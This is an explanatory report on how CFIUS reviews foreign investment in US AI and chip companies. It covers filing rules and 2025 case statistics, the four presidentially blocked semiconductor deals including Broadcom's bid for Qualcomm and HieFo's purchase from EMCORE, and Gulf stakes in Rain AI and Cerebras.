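# CFIUS and Foreign Investment in US AI and Semiconductor Companies

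## What is CFIUS, and which AI and chip investments can it review?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a US interagency body, chaired by the Secretary of the Treasury, that examines foreign investment in American businesses for national security risks. It can clear a deal, attach conditions to it or refer it to the President, who can block the deal or order the buyer to sell what it has bought. These powers come from Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, and most of the detailed rules are in part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. CFIUS can review deals only on national security grounds and has no mandate to weigh jobs, prices or competition.

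Whether CFIUS can review a foreign investment in an AI or chip company depends mostly on what the American business makes or holds and what rights the investor receives. The size of the stake matters less, so a 3 percent stake can require a filing while a 20 percent stake can fall outside review.

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975. At first, the committee essentially observed foreign investment, according to *CFIUS at 50* (2026) by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. In 1988 Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which wrote the review process into law and let the President block acquisitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) traces that amendment largely to concern about Japanese purchases of American defense firms. It traces the next statute, a 2007 act that established CFIUS itself in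 law, to a dispute over a Dubai company's plan to buy commercial operations at six US ports. Until 2018, the committee could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of a business. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) added four kinds of transaction, which the Treasury Department summarized when it proposed regulations in 2019: certain real estate deals, non-controlling stakes that carry specified rights in sensitive businesses, changes in an investor's existing rights, and arrangements meant to evade review.

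Nine officials sit on the committee: the Secretaries of the Treasury, State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Attorney General, the US Trade Representative and the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor take part without a vote. The Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farmland or agricultural technology.

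### How a case runs

A case usually begins when the buyer and the American company file either a declaration, a short form that CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a notice, a full filing that starts a 45-day review. CFIUS can respond to a declaration by clearing the deal, asking for a notice or opening a review on its own authority. It can also tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the short form. They may then close the deal, but without the legal protection of a clearance. Kirkland & Ellis recommends that parties with complicated ownership or sensitive technology consider starting with a notice, because if CFIUS asks for one after a declaration, the process typically takes several months longer.

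Parties who choose a notice normally submit a draft first, and the 45-day review starts only when CFIUS accepts the final version. During the review, the Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat, and Treasury and a second agency lead the case together. Since 2025, Treasury has also had an in-house office of scientists and engineers who can check a company's description of its technology. If concerns remain, CFIUS investigates for up to 45 more days. It also investigates deals that involve foreign government control or critical infrastructure, unless it determines that they will not impair national security. In extraordinary circumstances, CFIUS can add 15 days, as it did for eight notices in 2025.

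Including the President's 15 days, the statutory maximum is 120 days. A case can take much longer because deadlines pause when Congress fails to fund the government. CFIUS stated in its annual report for 2025 that funding lapses had paused deadlines in active cases for more than 120 days in total.

The committee judges risk by considering threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the foreign investor's intent and ability to do harm. Vulnerability is anything about the American business, such as a rare chip design or a military contract, that would give a hostile owner a way to do harm. Consequence is the damage to national security if the investor exploited that vulnerability. If a Canadian pension fund and a company directed by a rival government bid for the same chip designer, the vulnerability would be the same, but the company would pose a greater threat, so CFIUS could reasonably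 clear the fund's bid and oppose the company's. If the same company bought a chain of bakeries, it would pose little risk even if its intent were hostile, unless the bakeries were next to a missile base. The regulations assign no weights or scores to the three elements, so CFIUS must use its judgment to weigh them.

Within this framework, a 2022 executive order from President Biden directs the committee to consider factors including supply chain resilience, American technological leadership, cybersecurity, sensitive data and the cumulative effect of many investments in one industry. The order names microelectronics and artificial intelligence among the sectors that matter for technological leadership.

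Most cases end in clearance. A cleared deal receives a "safe harbor", which means neither CFIUS nor the President will reopen it unless, for example, the parties gave materially false information or seriously breached their conditions. This protection is the main reason to file voluntarily, because CFIUS can review an unfiled deal at any time, even years after it closes. If CFIUS sees a risk that conditions could resolve, it negotiates or imposes a mitigation agreement, whose binding terms might restrict who can enter a laboratory or sit on a board. Sometimes the 90 days run out before the two sides agree on terms, and the parties can then withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the 90-day period.

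If no conditions would be enough, the parties can abandon the deal or CFIUS can refer it to the President. To block it, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might take action that threatens to impair national security. The word "might" makes this standard fairly modest, since the government need not show that the investor has done anything wrong. The President must also find that no other law gives adequate and appropriate authority to deal with the danger, which makes Section 721 a power of last resort. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the general statute behind most US sanctions, does not count as another law for this purpose.

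Presidents have prohibited 11 transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Four involved semiconductors, including Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm and the sale of chip assets by EMCORE, a New Jersey company.

A presidential decision must be public, but almost everything else about a case is secret because the law requires CFIUS to keep the parties' submissions confidential, including the fact that they filed. The official record is therefore mainly presidential orders and yearly statistics. Most public information about other individual cases comes from the companies, which have their own reasons for disclosing or withholding it, or from unnamed people who speak to reporters.

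### Control and covered investments

CFIUS can review an investment in a company on either of two grounds. The older ground is control, which applies to US businesses in any industry. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Control*, defines control as the power to decide important matters of a business, whether or not the holder uses that power. Such matters include selling the main assets, closing a research facility, choosing senior managers and setting the policy on confidential technical information. There is no minimum percentage. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign private equity fund gains control by buying 7 percent of a company's voting shares along with a right to terminate significant contracts. In another, a 9 percent holder gains control through vetoes, including one over the dismissal of senior executives.

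Even a larger stake may not give a foreign investor control. A foreign company with 13 percent of the shares and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders, such as the right to buy new shares to avoid dilution. An investor that holds 20 percent but has signed an irrevocable agreement to stay passive does not have control either.

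FIRRMA opened the second route, for stakes without control, and here the nature of the target becomes decisive. The target must be a "TID U.S. business", where the letters stand for technology, infrastructure and data. As the regulation reproduced by FindLaw sets out, a company qualifies if it produces, designs, tests, manufactures, fabricates or develops critical technologies, if it performs certain functions for critical infrastructure, or if it maintains or collects sensitive personal data of US citizens. A non-controlling stake in such a company is a "covered investment" when it brings at least one of the rights that appear in FindLaw's *Covered investment*:

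- access to material technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, the right to nominate someone to one, or the right to send an observer;
- involvement, beyond voting shares, in substantive decisions about the company's critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive data.

A board observer does not vote but hears what the directors hear, which at a young chip company can include the product plan and the names of customers. Because of that access, the rule can cover an investment that comes with an observer seat, but not one that provides only money. This distinction mattered when the AI chip maker Cerebras restructured its Gulf investor's stake into non-voting shares.

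Whether a chip company counts as a TID U.S. business depends largely on export law. The definition in eCFR's *Critical technologies* includes weapons on the US Munitions List, several kinds of nuclear equipment, and many items on the Commerce Control List, the Commerce Department's list of goods, software and technology that may need an export license. An item on the Commerce list counts if the department controls it under a multilateral agreement or for reasons such as regional stability, the reason for US controls on advanced AI chips. A firm that designs such chips is therefore a TID U.S. business, but a firm does not become one merely by buying them and training models on them.

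Because of this link, Commerce can change which minority stakes CFIUS may review by editing its list. It most recently did so on November 16, 2026, when it added controls on advanced semiconductors and other computing items, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom qualify as "excepted investors". Their non-controlling stakes are not covered investments, but CFIUS can still review a deal that gives them control. A foreign limited partner in an American-run fund also generally makes no covered investment in the companies the fund backs, provided that the partner has no say over the fund's decisions and no access to those companies' technical secrets. This holds even if the partner sits on the fund's advisory committee.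 eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds* lists the conditions.

### When the parties must file

Filing is voluntary for most deals that CFIUS can review, but mandatory in two situations. eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* gives the current tests for both.

One rule requires the parties to file if the US business makes or develops a critical technology that would need a US export authorization to go to the investor, and the investor is gaining control of the business or making a covered investment in it. The investor's owners matter too. Suppose a company buys an American manufacturer whose technology could be exported to the buyer's country without a license. The parties must still file if a citizen of a country where the export would need a license holds 25 percent of the buyer's votes. License exceptions in the export rules generally don't remove the filing requirement, apart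 from a few that the regulation names.

Before this test was introduced in 2020, the duty to file depended on whether the business belonged to a listed industry, as Kelley Drye's *New Export Control Test for CFIUS Mandatory Critical Technology Filings* (2020) explains. Two worked examples in the current regulation still use the old industry list, so a reader who relies on the first could wrongly conclude that a chip deal needs no filing. If a product is added to the control list after the parties sign a binding agreement but before they close, the change creates no duty to file, although CFIUS may still have jurisdiction.

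In the other situation, a filing is mandatory when a foreign government has a "substantial interest" in an investor that acquires a substantial interest in a TID U.S. business. eCFR's *Substantial interest* sets the thresholds at 49 percent of the votes in the investor and 25 percent of the votes in the U.S. business. The rule treats a parent as owning all of its subsidiary. If a government holds 75 percent of a company that holds 51 percent of the investor, the government's share of the investor counts as 75 percent. If the company holds only 49 percent of the investor and is not its parent, the government's share is 36.75 percent and this filing requirement does not apply.

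If a general partner runs the fund, only the government's interest in the general partner counts, so a government could supply most of the money as a limited partner without triggering this test.

Excepted investors do not have to file under the technology test, and the governments of the four excepted countries do not trigger the government test. Some US-managed funds are also exempt. Other investors who meet either test must file either a declaration or a notice at least 30 days before closing.

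A party that fails to make a mandatory filing can be fined up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (Alvarez & Marsal, 2025). The fixed sum was $250,000 until December 26, 2024 (Crowell & Moring, *CFIUS Finalizes Regulations to Increase Penalties, Expand Subpoena Authority*, 2024). For breach of a mitigation agreement, the maximum can instead be based on the value of the US business (Davis Polk, 2024). CFIUS formally found two failures to make a mandatory filing in 2025, but Kirkland & Ellis found no penalty for that year in the committee's public materials.

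Treasury is also preparing a Known Investor Program, in which frequent filers would provide detailed information about themselves in advance and could then expect a faster process. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that the program should start in 2027. *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (HSF Kramer, 2026) notes that it would neither change filing requirements nor guarantee an outcome.

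### An invented example

Suppose a foreign government owns all of an investment fund and manages it directly, and the country is not one of the four excepted countries. The fund considers three possible stakes in an American AI chip designer. Exporting the designer's technology to that country would require a US license, and no exception applies. The fund then considers the same three stakes in a software company that has no export-controlled technology and no role in critical infrastructure.

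| Stake | AI chip designer | Software company without sensitive personal data | Software company with sensitive personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, non-voting, no other rights | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction | No jurisdiction |
| 3% with a board observer | Jurisdiction; must file | No jurisdiction | Jurisdiction; filing voluntary |
| 30% with votes and a board observer | Jurisdiction; must file | Jurisdiction only if the fund gains control; filing voluntary | Jurisdiction; must file |

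In the first row, the fund has invested money but received nothing that would let CFIUS review the deal under either route. CFIUS could review it if a side letter gave the fund access to chip designs, or if the parties later added a board right.

The observer seat makes the 3 percent stake in the chip designer a covered investment. The parties must file because of the export license. The fund's state ownership does not trigger the requirement, since 3 percent is far below the 25 percent threshold, and a private investor from the same country would also have to file.

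At 30 percent, filing is mandatory for two separate reasons, the technology and the government's ownership. Whether the fund also gains control depends on the other shareholders. A 30 percent stake could be enough for control if the remaining shares are spread among hundreds of holders, but it might not be if a founder keeps 60 percent. The observer seat makes the stake a covered investment either way, so CFIUS does not have to show control. Without the seat or any other special right, it would have to, because voting one's shares does not count as involvement in the company's decisions.

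If the software company holds no sensitive data, it is not a TID U.S. business, and CFIUS can review only a stake that brings control. An AI developer could be in this position even if its models were among the best in the world, because technical importance does not by itself make a technology "critical" under the regulation. One of the regulation's examples of a business with sensitive data is a credit reporting agency that has consumer reports on more than a million people. If the software company held such records, the observer seat would give CFIUS jurisdiction but would not require a filing, while the 30 percent stake would require one because of the government behind the fund.

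### The caseload in 2025

CFIUS assessed 140 declarations in 2025, 51 of which the parties described as mandatory. It cleared 92 and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. Parties also filed 207 notices, and CFIUS investigated 114 of them.

Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS could not identify adequate conditions or the parties refused the ones it proposed. The committee adopted mitigation measures or conditions for 25 notices, about 12 percent. Only 15 of those notices were cleared with conditions. According to Kirkland & Ellis, the rest involved terms for deals that the parties were abandoning or temporary measures while a case was pending.

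Two presidential decisions make up the rest of the official count. CFIUS lists each decision under the year its review began, so its table may not match a list of orders by signing date.

The 347 declarations and notices cover fewer than 347 deals. A deal whose parties withdraw and refile appears once for each notice, and one that begins as a declaration and continues as a notice appears in both totals. Parties refiled 37 of the withdrawn notices within 2025, and subtracting these from the total number of notices leaves about 170. Chinese investors accounted for the most notices, 33, but CFIUS reported that Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada led when it counted each transaction once. The official tables have no category for AI companies, but they have one for makers of semiconductors and other electronic components. Notices in that category rose from 4 in 2024 to 17 in 2025, though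 a single chip deal with three notices would count as three of the 17.

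## Why have presidents blocked four chip deals?

Four of the 11 presidential prohibitions on the Congressional Research Service list, which runs to late August 2026, involved semiconductors. No other industry appears more than once. President Obama stopped a Chinese-backed buyer from acquiring the American business of Aixtron in 2016. President Trump blocked the sale of Lattice in 2017 and Broadcom's takeover of Qualcomm in 2018, and in January 2026 he ordered HieFo to give up chip assets it had already bought from EMCORE. The government never enforced two of the 11 orders, neither of which concerned chips.

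In three of the four chip cases, the buyer had Chinese money or a Chinese owner, and the government feared that the buyer would gain technology or divert supplies. The fourth buyer, Broadcom, was based in Singapore, and the government feared that it would cut Qualcomm's research. That would help Chinese competitors even if they never obtained Qualcomm's technology.

### Aixtron and Lattice

Aixtron is a German company whose machines grow the thin crystal layers in LEDs and some specialized chips. The buyer, Grand Chip, belonged to a Chinese investment fund, and some of its financing came from China's state-backed semiconductor fund. CFIUS had jurisdiction only because Aixtron had a business in California. The Treasury Department said the risk was the military use of Aixtron's technical knowledge, to which the California business contributed. CFIUS advised the companies to withdraw, but they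 declined, so the case went to Obama. His order blocked only the purchase of the American business, but Grand Chip dropped its bid for the whole company within a week.

Lattice, an Oregon company, designs programmable chips, which customers can configure after manufacture. Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm with Chinese state funding, offered about $1.3 billion for it. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin cited the buyer's Chinese backing and the security of the semiconductor supply chain as reasons for blocking the deal, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Broadcom-Qualcomm Blocked Deal Shows Expanding CFIUS Reach in High-Tech Sector*. The federal government also used Lattice's products, so it had an interest in who controlled their design.

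### Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm

Qualcomm, based in San Diego, designs mobile phone chips and licenses its patents to other manufacturers. Broadcom, which also makes communications chips, had moved from the United States to Singapore for tax purposes, according to Fox Business' *Broadcom's hostile bid for Qualcomm confirmed as a security risk*. In November 2017 it announced it would move back, and Trump called it "one of the really great, great companies", as Business Standard later reported. Broadcom made an offer for Qualcomm within days.

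Qualcomm (2018) told its shareholders that Broadcom's offers of $70, $82 and finally $79 a share all materially undervalued the company. Broadcom therefore asked the shareholders to elect six new directors, a majority of the board, at the annual meeting on March 6, 2018, so that the new board could approve the merger. To help pay for the deal, worth about $117 billion, Broadcom (2018) arranged up to $100 billion in credit from 12 financial institutions and another $6 billion from investment funds.

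On January 29, Qualcomm asked CFIUS to review Broadcom's campaign for the board seats. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Why CFIUS Intervened In Broadcom* calls it highly unusual for one party to file without the other's knowledge. Senator John Cornyn, a sponsor of the bill that became FIRRMA, and other members of Congress also pressed the committee to act.

On March 4, two days before the vote, Treasury filed its own notice, which widened the review from the board election to the whole takeover. The same day, CFIUS issued an *Interim Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of Qualcomm, Inc. by Broadcom Limited* (2018), which delayed the shareholder meeting by 30 days and barred Qualcomm from accepting any merger with Broadcom in the meantime. Broadcom also had to give CFIUS five business days' notice before taking any step toward moving to the United States.

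The notice requirement mattered because CFIUS might lose jurisdiction if Broadcom became an American company before it took over Qualcomm. Broadcom expected to finish its move by April 3, and the 30-day delay would end on April 5.

On March 6 Broadcom asked CFIUS for an emergency waiver. Three hours later, while officials were still considering the request, it filed papers for the move with a court in Singapore. CFIUS warned on March 8 that the filing did not comply with the order, and that taking part in a hearing the next day would not either. Broadcom took part in the hearing anyway. It also filed a proxy statement with the US securities regulator and sent it to its shareholders.

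Treasury cited three violations in a March 11 letter, which Qualcomm published in a *Form 8-K* (2018), the form US companies use to report major events to investors. Treasury wrote that the investigation had so far confirmed the government's concerns and gave Broadcom until noon the next day to submit anything more. On March 12, Broadcom replied publicly that national security was no obstacle because it had never planned to buy Qualcomm before completing its move.

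Trump prohibited the takeover that day. His order, *Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited* (2018) in the Federal Register, also disqualified all 15 of Broadcom's candidates for director. Broadcom withdrew its offer two days later. In a statement (2018), it said it was disappointed but would comply, and would continue its move to the United States.

### Why would less research threaten national security?

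Trump gave no reasons in the order beyond the two findings the statute requires. The fullest public explanation is a letter the U.S. Treasury Department sent to both companies' lawyers on March 5, which Qualcomm attached to its *Form 8-K* (2018) of March 6. Treasury wrote that its concerns were in significant part classified. It also made two arguments, one about mobile standards and one about military supply.

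The argument about standards begins with the $106 billion Broadcom had arranged to borrow, which according to Treasury would have been the largest corporate acquisition loan on record. A company with that much debt needs cash quickly, and research that takes ten years to earn a return is an obvious place to cut. Treasury also wrote that research spending had fallen after Broadcom's earlier acquisitions, and it cited press reports that the company had spent six times as much on acquisitions as on research over about a dozen years.

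Broadcom might also have reduced Qualcomm's income from patent licensing, which Qualcomm relied on to fund its research. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had called the licensing model "broken" without explaining how he would change it.

Treasury then connected research spending to national security through 5G, the generation of mobile networks under development at the time. Phones and networks from different manufacturers work together because companies agree on common standards, and the companies with the best research have the most influence over those standards. Qualcomm had been a leader in setting the 3G and 4G standards and was ahead on 5G. Treasury expected that if Qualcomm fell behind, Chinese companies would compete for its place, above all Huawei, a network equipment maker that US officials considered a security threat. Huawei already owned about 10 percent of the patents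 essential to 5G. The US government trusted Qualcomm and did not want to rely on networks whose standards Chinese companies dominated.

The supply argument is that the Defense Department might have had no quick replacement if a new owner limited or ended Qualcomm's supply. Qualcomm held sole-source classified contracts with the department, and military programs relied on its products.

The evidence for the standards argument is uneven. Broadcom itself had announced the financing, which was for up to $100 billion in credit, including $5 billion that it could draw and repay as needed. The evidence that Broadcom neglected research is weaker because it came partly from press reports and allegations by former employees. A company may also have a high ratio of acquisitions to research simply because it buys many other companies. The prediction that Broadcom would change the licensing model came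 partly from Qualcomm, which was fighting the takeover.

Treasury also acknowledged that the United States still dominated standard setting. It did not estimate how far Qualcomm's research would have to fall before Huawei could take the lead. The public evidence therefore makes the danger plausible but does not show it was likely. That may still have been enough under Section 721's low "might" standard.

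The supply argument rests on fewer assumptions, but it is a weaker reason to block a deal, because CFIUS can instead require the buyer to guarantee supplies to the government for a set period. CFIUS listed such guarantees among the conditions it adopted in 2025. A promise to keep Qualcomm at the front of 5G research would have been much harder to write and enforce. If the unclassified reasons decided the case, concern about research probably mattered more than supply.

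The law firm Freshfields raised a broader objection in *President Trump Blocks Broadcom Takeover of Qualcomm Despite Re-Domiciliation Efforts* (2018). An American private equity firm could have loaded Qualcomm with the same debt and changed its licensing in the same way. The damage to Qualcomm's research would have been the same, but CFIUS could not have stopped the deal because it has power only over foreign buyers. This does not make the order unlawful, because Section 721 directs the committee to consider a deal's effects on American technological leadership and does not require that the harm come from loyalty to a foreign government.

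The government may have had a further reason to treat Broadcom differently. Treasury mentioned risks from Broadcom's relationships with "third party foreign entities" but did not publicly identify them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the case depended on Broadcom's research plans or on foreign connections that a domestic buyer would not have had.

### Did CFIUS have jurisdiction over Broadcom's bid?

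Some lawyers doubted that CFIUS could intervene before Qualcomm had agreed to a merger. Kirkland & Ellis wrote in *CFIUS Weighs in on Broadcom Qualcomm Fight* (2018) that there was a "colorable argument", meaning one a court could take seriously, that the committee had exceeded its authority. An election of directors does not by itself transfer control of a company, and Broadcom described its nominees as independent. BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that CFIUS rarely examined mergers before the companies had reached an agreement.

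In its interim order, CFIUS treated the election and the merger as parts of one takeover. Broadcom had already published a proposed merger agreement and was seeking a majority of the board to get it approved. On this view, the committee could act before the new directors voted on the deal. The reasoning seems sound as long as the nominees were likely to support the merger, and Broadcom had little reason to nominate people who wouldn't. It also explains why Treasury filed its own notice, since Qualcomm's had covered only the campaign for board seats.

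Broadcom's planned move raised a different issue. The company was still based in Singapore on March 12, so Trump could treat it as a foreign buyer. If the move had been complete, the government would have had to show that foreigners still controlled Broadcom, which would have been difficult if its shares were widely held. No court settled either issue because Broadcom complied with the order.

Mnuchin said that the decision concerned only this transaction, in the *Statement by Secretary Mnuchin on the President's Decision Regarding Broadcom's Takeover Attempt* (2018). Broadcom finished moving its legal home to the United States that spring and soon agreed to buy CA Technologies, an American software company. In October, a forged Defense Department memo circulated in Congress, suggesting that CFIUS might need to review the purchase. Broadcom (2018) responded that both companies were American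 and that CFIUS had no basis for a review. The purchase closed the next month. Broadcom had the same chief executive and was still growing through large acquisitions, but it was now outside CFIUS's jurisdiction because it was legally based in the United States.

Broadcom has since become important to the American AI industry. According to Apollo (2026), Broadcom set up a financing program in June 2026 with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help its customers pay for AI computing, starting with Anthropic. Broadcom's later success does not show what would have happened to Qualcomm's research under $106 billion of debt.

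### HieFo's purchase from EMCORE

In the fourth chip deal, EMCORE sold its digital chips business to HieFo for $2.92 million on April 30, 2024. Broadcom's bid was about 40,000 times as large. The sale included the equipment EMCORE used to make indium phosphide wafers in Alhambra, California. Indium phosphide is a semiconductor suited to lasers and light detectors, including those in the fiber-optic links of data centers. EMCORE (2024) described the business as discontinued and outside its core operations. HieFo rented space at the same site to continue production.

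HieFo's founder, Genzao Zhang, had been EMCORE's vice president of engineering, according to Arnold & Porter's *EO Requires HieFo Divestment of Emcore Digital Chips Business* (2026). The law firm says the purchase closed in September 2024, but EMCORE says it closed on April 30.

Bloomberg Law's *Trump Blocks HieFo Chip Deal With Emcore, Citing Security* (2026) reported that, according to the order, HieFo is a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen. CFIUS rules treat an American company under foreign control as a foreign buyer, so HieFo's Delaware incorporation did not exempt it from the committee's jurisdiction.

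The parties did not file with CFIUS before closing. HieFo submitted a notice only after the CFIUS team that looks for unfiled deals had found the purchase and investigated it. The U.S. Treasury Department identified two risks. HieFo's ownership could give access to EMCORE's intellectual property and expertise, and chips made in Alhambra could go to buyers outside the United States. EMCORE, which had a new owner by then, said it had cooperated fully and that HieFo had been unable to resolve the government's concerns.

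On January 2, 2026, Trump ordered HieFo to divest everything it had bought, giving it 180 days, until July 1. Semiconductor Today reported that HieFo must also certify that it has destroyed or transferred the related intellectual property, and that CFIUS then has 90 days to verify this. Until CFIUS is satisfied, HieFo may not give outsiders access to the assets or to secret technical information about them.

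Neither the government nor HieFo appears to have announced a completed sale. HieFo has not necessarily missed the deadline, because the order published in the Federal Register lets CFIUS agencies extend it.

The low price suggests that the business had little commercial value to EMCORE, but it is a poor measure of the security risk. A small factory can have know-how that took years to develop, and a customer may have few other suppliers. A forced sale deals well with the supply risk because a new owner can decide who gets the chips, but it is less effective at protecting know-how. HieFo ran the business for about 20 months before the order, and Zhang had worked on EMCORE's technology before that. Even if HieFo hands over the designs and equipment, its staff will still remember how to make the chips.

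### Deals that end without an order

Most buyers who cannot satisfy CFIUS give up before the President has to decide. Withdrawing spares them a public finding that their deal might threaten national security. In 2025, seven deals ended in withdrawal and two by presidential order. Only nine of the 2,263 notices filed between 2016 and 2025 led to presidential decisions.

The four chip cases are therefore unusual among failed deals. The buyers of Aixtron and Lattice pursued their deals despite the committee's objections, and Broadcom was trying to finish its move before the investigation ended. HieFo already owned what it had bought, so it could not just abandon the deal. CFIUS may also still need to act after parties decide to abandon a deal. In 2025, it imposed temporary conditions on five notices until the parties had ended their deals, and it signed agreements in two more cases to address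 risks that remained afterward.

Makers of semiconductors and other electronic components accounted for only about 6 percent of all notices to the committee from 2023 to 2025. The jump from 4 notices in 2024 to 17 in 2025 was mostly a recovery, since there had been 16 in 2023. The category had 4 declarations in each of the three years.

These figures are only a rough guide to foreign interest in American chip companies. They include refiled notices and use an industry code that also covers products such as circuit boards and connectors. The code leaves out companies that make chipmaking machines, which are classified under industrial machinery, so a deal like Aixtron's would not appear in the semiconductor total.

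## How has CFIUS treated Gulf money in AI companies?

Gulf governments control some of the world's largest investment funds, including Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) in the United Arab Emirates, the Public Investment Fund (PIF) in Saudi Arabia and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA). None of the 11 presidential prohibitions targeted a Gulf buyer, and Gulf investors now own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They have had more trouble investing in AI chip designers. A Saudi fund reportedly sold its shares in Rain AI because CFIUS told it to, and the Abu Dhabi company G42 never completed a $335 million purchase of shares in Cerebras.

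### The concern about China

US officials have worried mainly that Gulf investors would pass American technology to China. *Mideast wealth funds draw greater U.S. scrutiny over China ties* (The Spokesman-Review, November 2023) cites unnamed people who said officials feared that critical technology and data could reach Beijing through the UAE. At the time, the Biden administration was reviewing more than half a dozen acquisitions, including deals by ADIA, Mubadala and PIF.

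The advisory firm Global SWF estimated that Gulf funds' investments in China grew from about $100 million in 2022 to $2.3 billion in 2023, though the funds also took part in US deals worth more than $23 billion that year. G42, an AI company partly owned by Mubadala, built a team in China and recruited a former executive of the Chinese retailer JD.com for its $10 billion technology fund.

Officials were especially worried about Abu Dhabi because the same few royals decide its security policy, foreign policy and state investments. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chaired G42, and his business empire included ADIA. An investor with such a chairman might share a chip design for diplomatic reasons even if it made no commercial sense. But his promise to protect the design might also be more reliable than an ordinary fund manager's, because he has authority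 over both the investor and the security services.

The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said his country was working closely with CFIUS to protect sensitive technology. Gulf officials said they were not trying to replace the United States as their main investment partner. But several Gulf funds balked at opening their full records to a foreign government when CFIUS asked for access to their internal books, according to unnamed people.

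The funds' reluctance made their assurances harder to check, but it is not evidence that they were hiding Chinese partners, since most governments would object to another country inspecting their accounts. The public case against the funds was also weak, because the people who described the concern gave no example of a Gulf investor passing American technology to China.

Members of Congress had similar worries about G42. In 2024 Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, said he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies", as NBC Miami later reported. Microsoft then announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42.

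### How often Gulf investors file

Investors from the UAE filed 61 notices from 2023 to 2025, according to CFIUS. Only China, with 92, and Japan, with 62, had more.

| Investor's home country | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 21 | 18 | 61 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Qatar | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The UAE total had been six in 2022 and zero in 2021. The increase probably came from both greater investment and closer scrutiny. Emily Kilcrease, who had worked on CFIUS matters at the Office of the US Trade Representative, said in 2023 that one would expect CFIUS to review some Gulf technology investments even if it ultimately approved them.

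The figures cover every industry and include refiled notices. Of the 61 UAE notices, 42 involved finance, information and services, a group that includes software companies, and seven involved manufacturers, a group that includes chipmakers. CFIUS does not publish outcomes by country, so the totals do not show how many Gulf deals it cleared or the parties abandoned.

### Prosperity7 and Rain AI

Rain AI is a Silicon Valley startup that designs brain-inspired AI chips meant to save power by moving less data between memory and processor. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was an early investor. In 2022 Rain raised $25 million in a round with Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture fund controlled by the Saudi oil company Aramco, as a lead investor.

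Prosperity7 sold its shares after CFIUS reviewed the deal and told the fund to unwind it, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg News' *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). The data firm PitchBook identified the buyer as Grep VC, another Silicon Valley investor. Altman and the three companies did not respond to requests for comment, and CFIUS declined to discuss the case.

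If this account is right, Prosperity7 probably agreed to sell under pressure, since no presidential order required it to divest from Rain. CFIUS can also require a sale through a mitigation agreement, and it listed divestiture of all or part of a business among the terms it used in 2025.

Bloomberg did not report the size of the stake or the committee's reasons. Lead investors often ask for a board seat or access to technical information. Either could have made even a small stake a covered investment, but it is not known whether Prosperity7 had them.

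Aramco had invested billions of dollars in China's energy sector, which may have worried CFIUS. These investments alone are weak evidence that Aramco would share chip designs with China, since China is a natural market for an oil producer. CFIUS may have had intelligence about a more specific risk.

### G42 and Cerebras

The Cerebras case is better documented because the company described it in filings for its stock market listing. Cerebras makes AI processors the size of a dinner plate, each from an entire silicon wafer. G42 accounted for 83 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2023, according to XM's *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay*.

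In May 2024 G42 agreed to become a major shareholder in Cerebras as well. According to Cerebras's final prospectus, dated May 13, 2026, G42 would pay $335 million for about 22.9 million shares, or $14.66 each, if regulators approved. It also received an option to buy more shares at 17.5 percent below their market value if it bought between $500 million and $5 billion of additional products and services, and its potential gain from the option rose with the amount it bought.

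The companies filed a joint voluntary notice with CFIUS in July 2024. In September they changed the planned purchase to non-voting stock with otherwise identical rights. They argued that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over non-voting shares and asked to withdraw the notice.

A non-voting stake can be a covered investment if it gives the investor access to secret technical information. G42 already had close technical ties to Cerebras. G42 owned Condor Galaxy, a cloud service through which Cerebras sold computing power, and the two companies collaborated on research. CFIUS may have wanted to know whether the investment would give G42 more access than it already had as a customer.

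Parties need the committee's approval to withdraw a notice it has accepted, and CFIUS did not grant that approval for about six months. By then, the companies had agreed in principle to further changes. If the purchase went ahead, G42 would buy non-voting stock under a separate new agreement. The companies would also remove the price and volume commitments from G42's commercial contract with Cerebras. CFIUS allowed the withdrawal on March 27, 2025, based on what the companies had told it, according to the prospectus.

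Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). EnterpriseAM went further with the headline *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*. But withdrawing a notice does not give the parties the safe harbor that clearance would.

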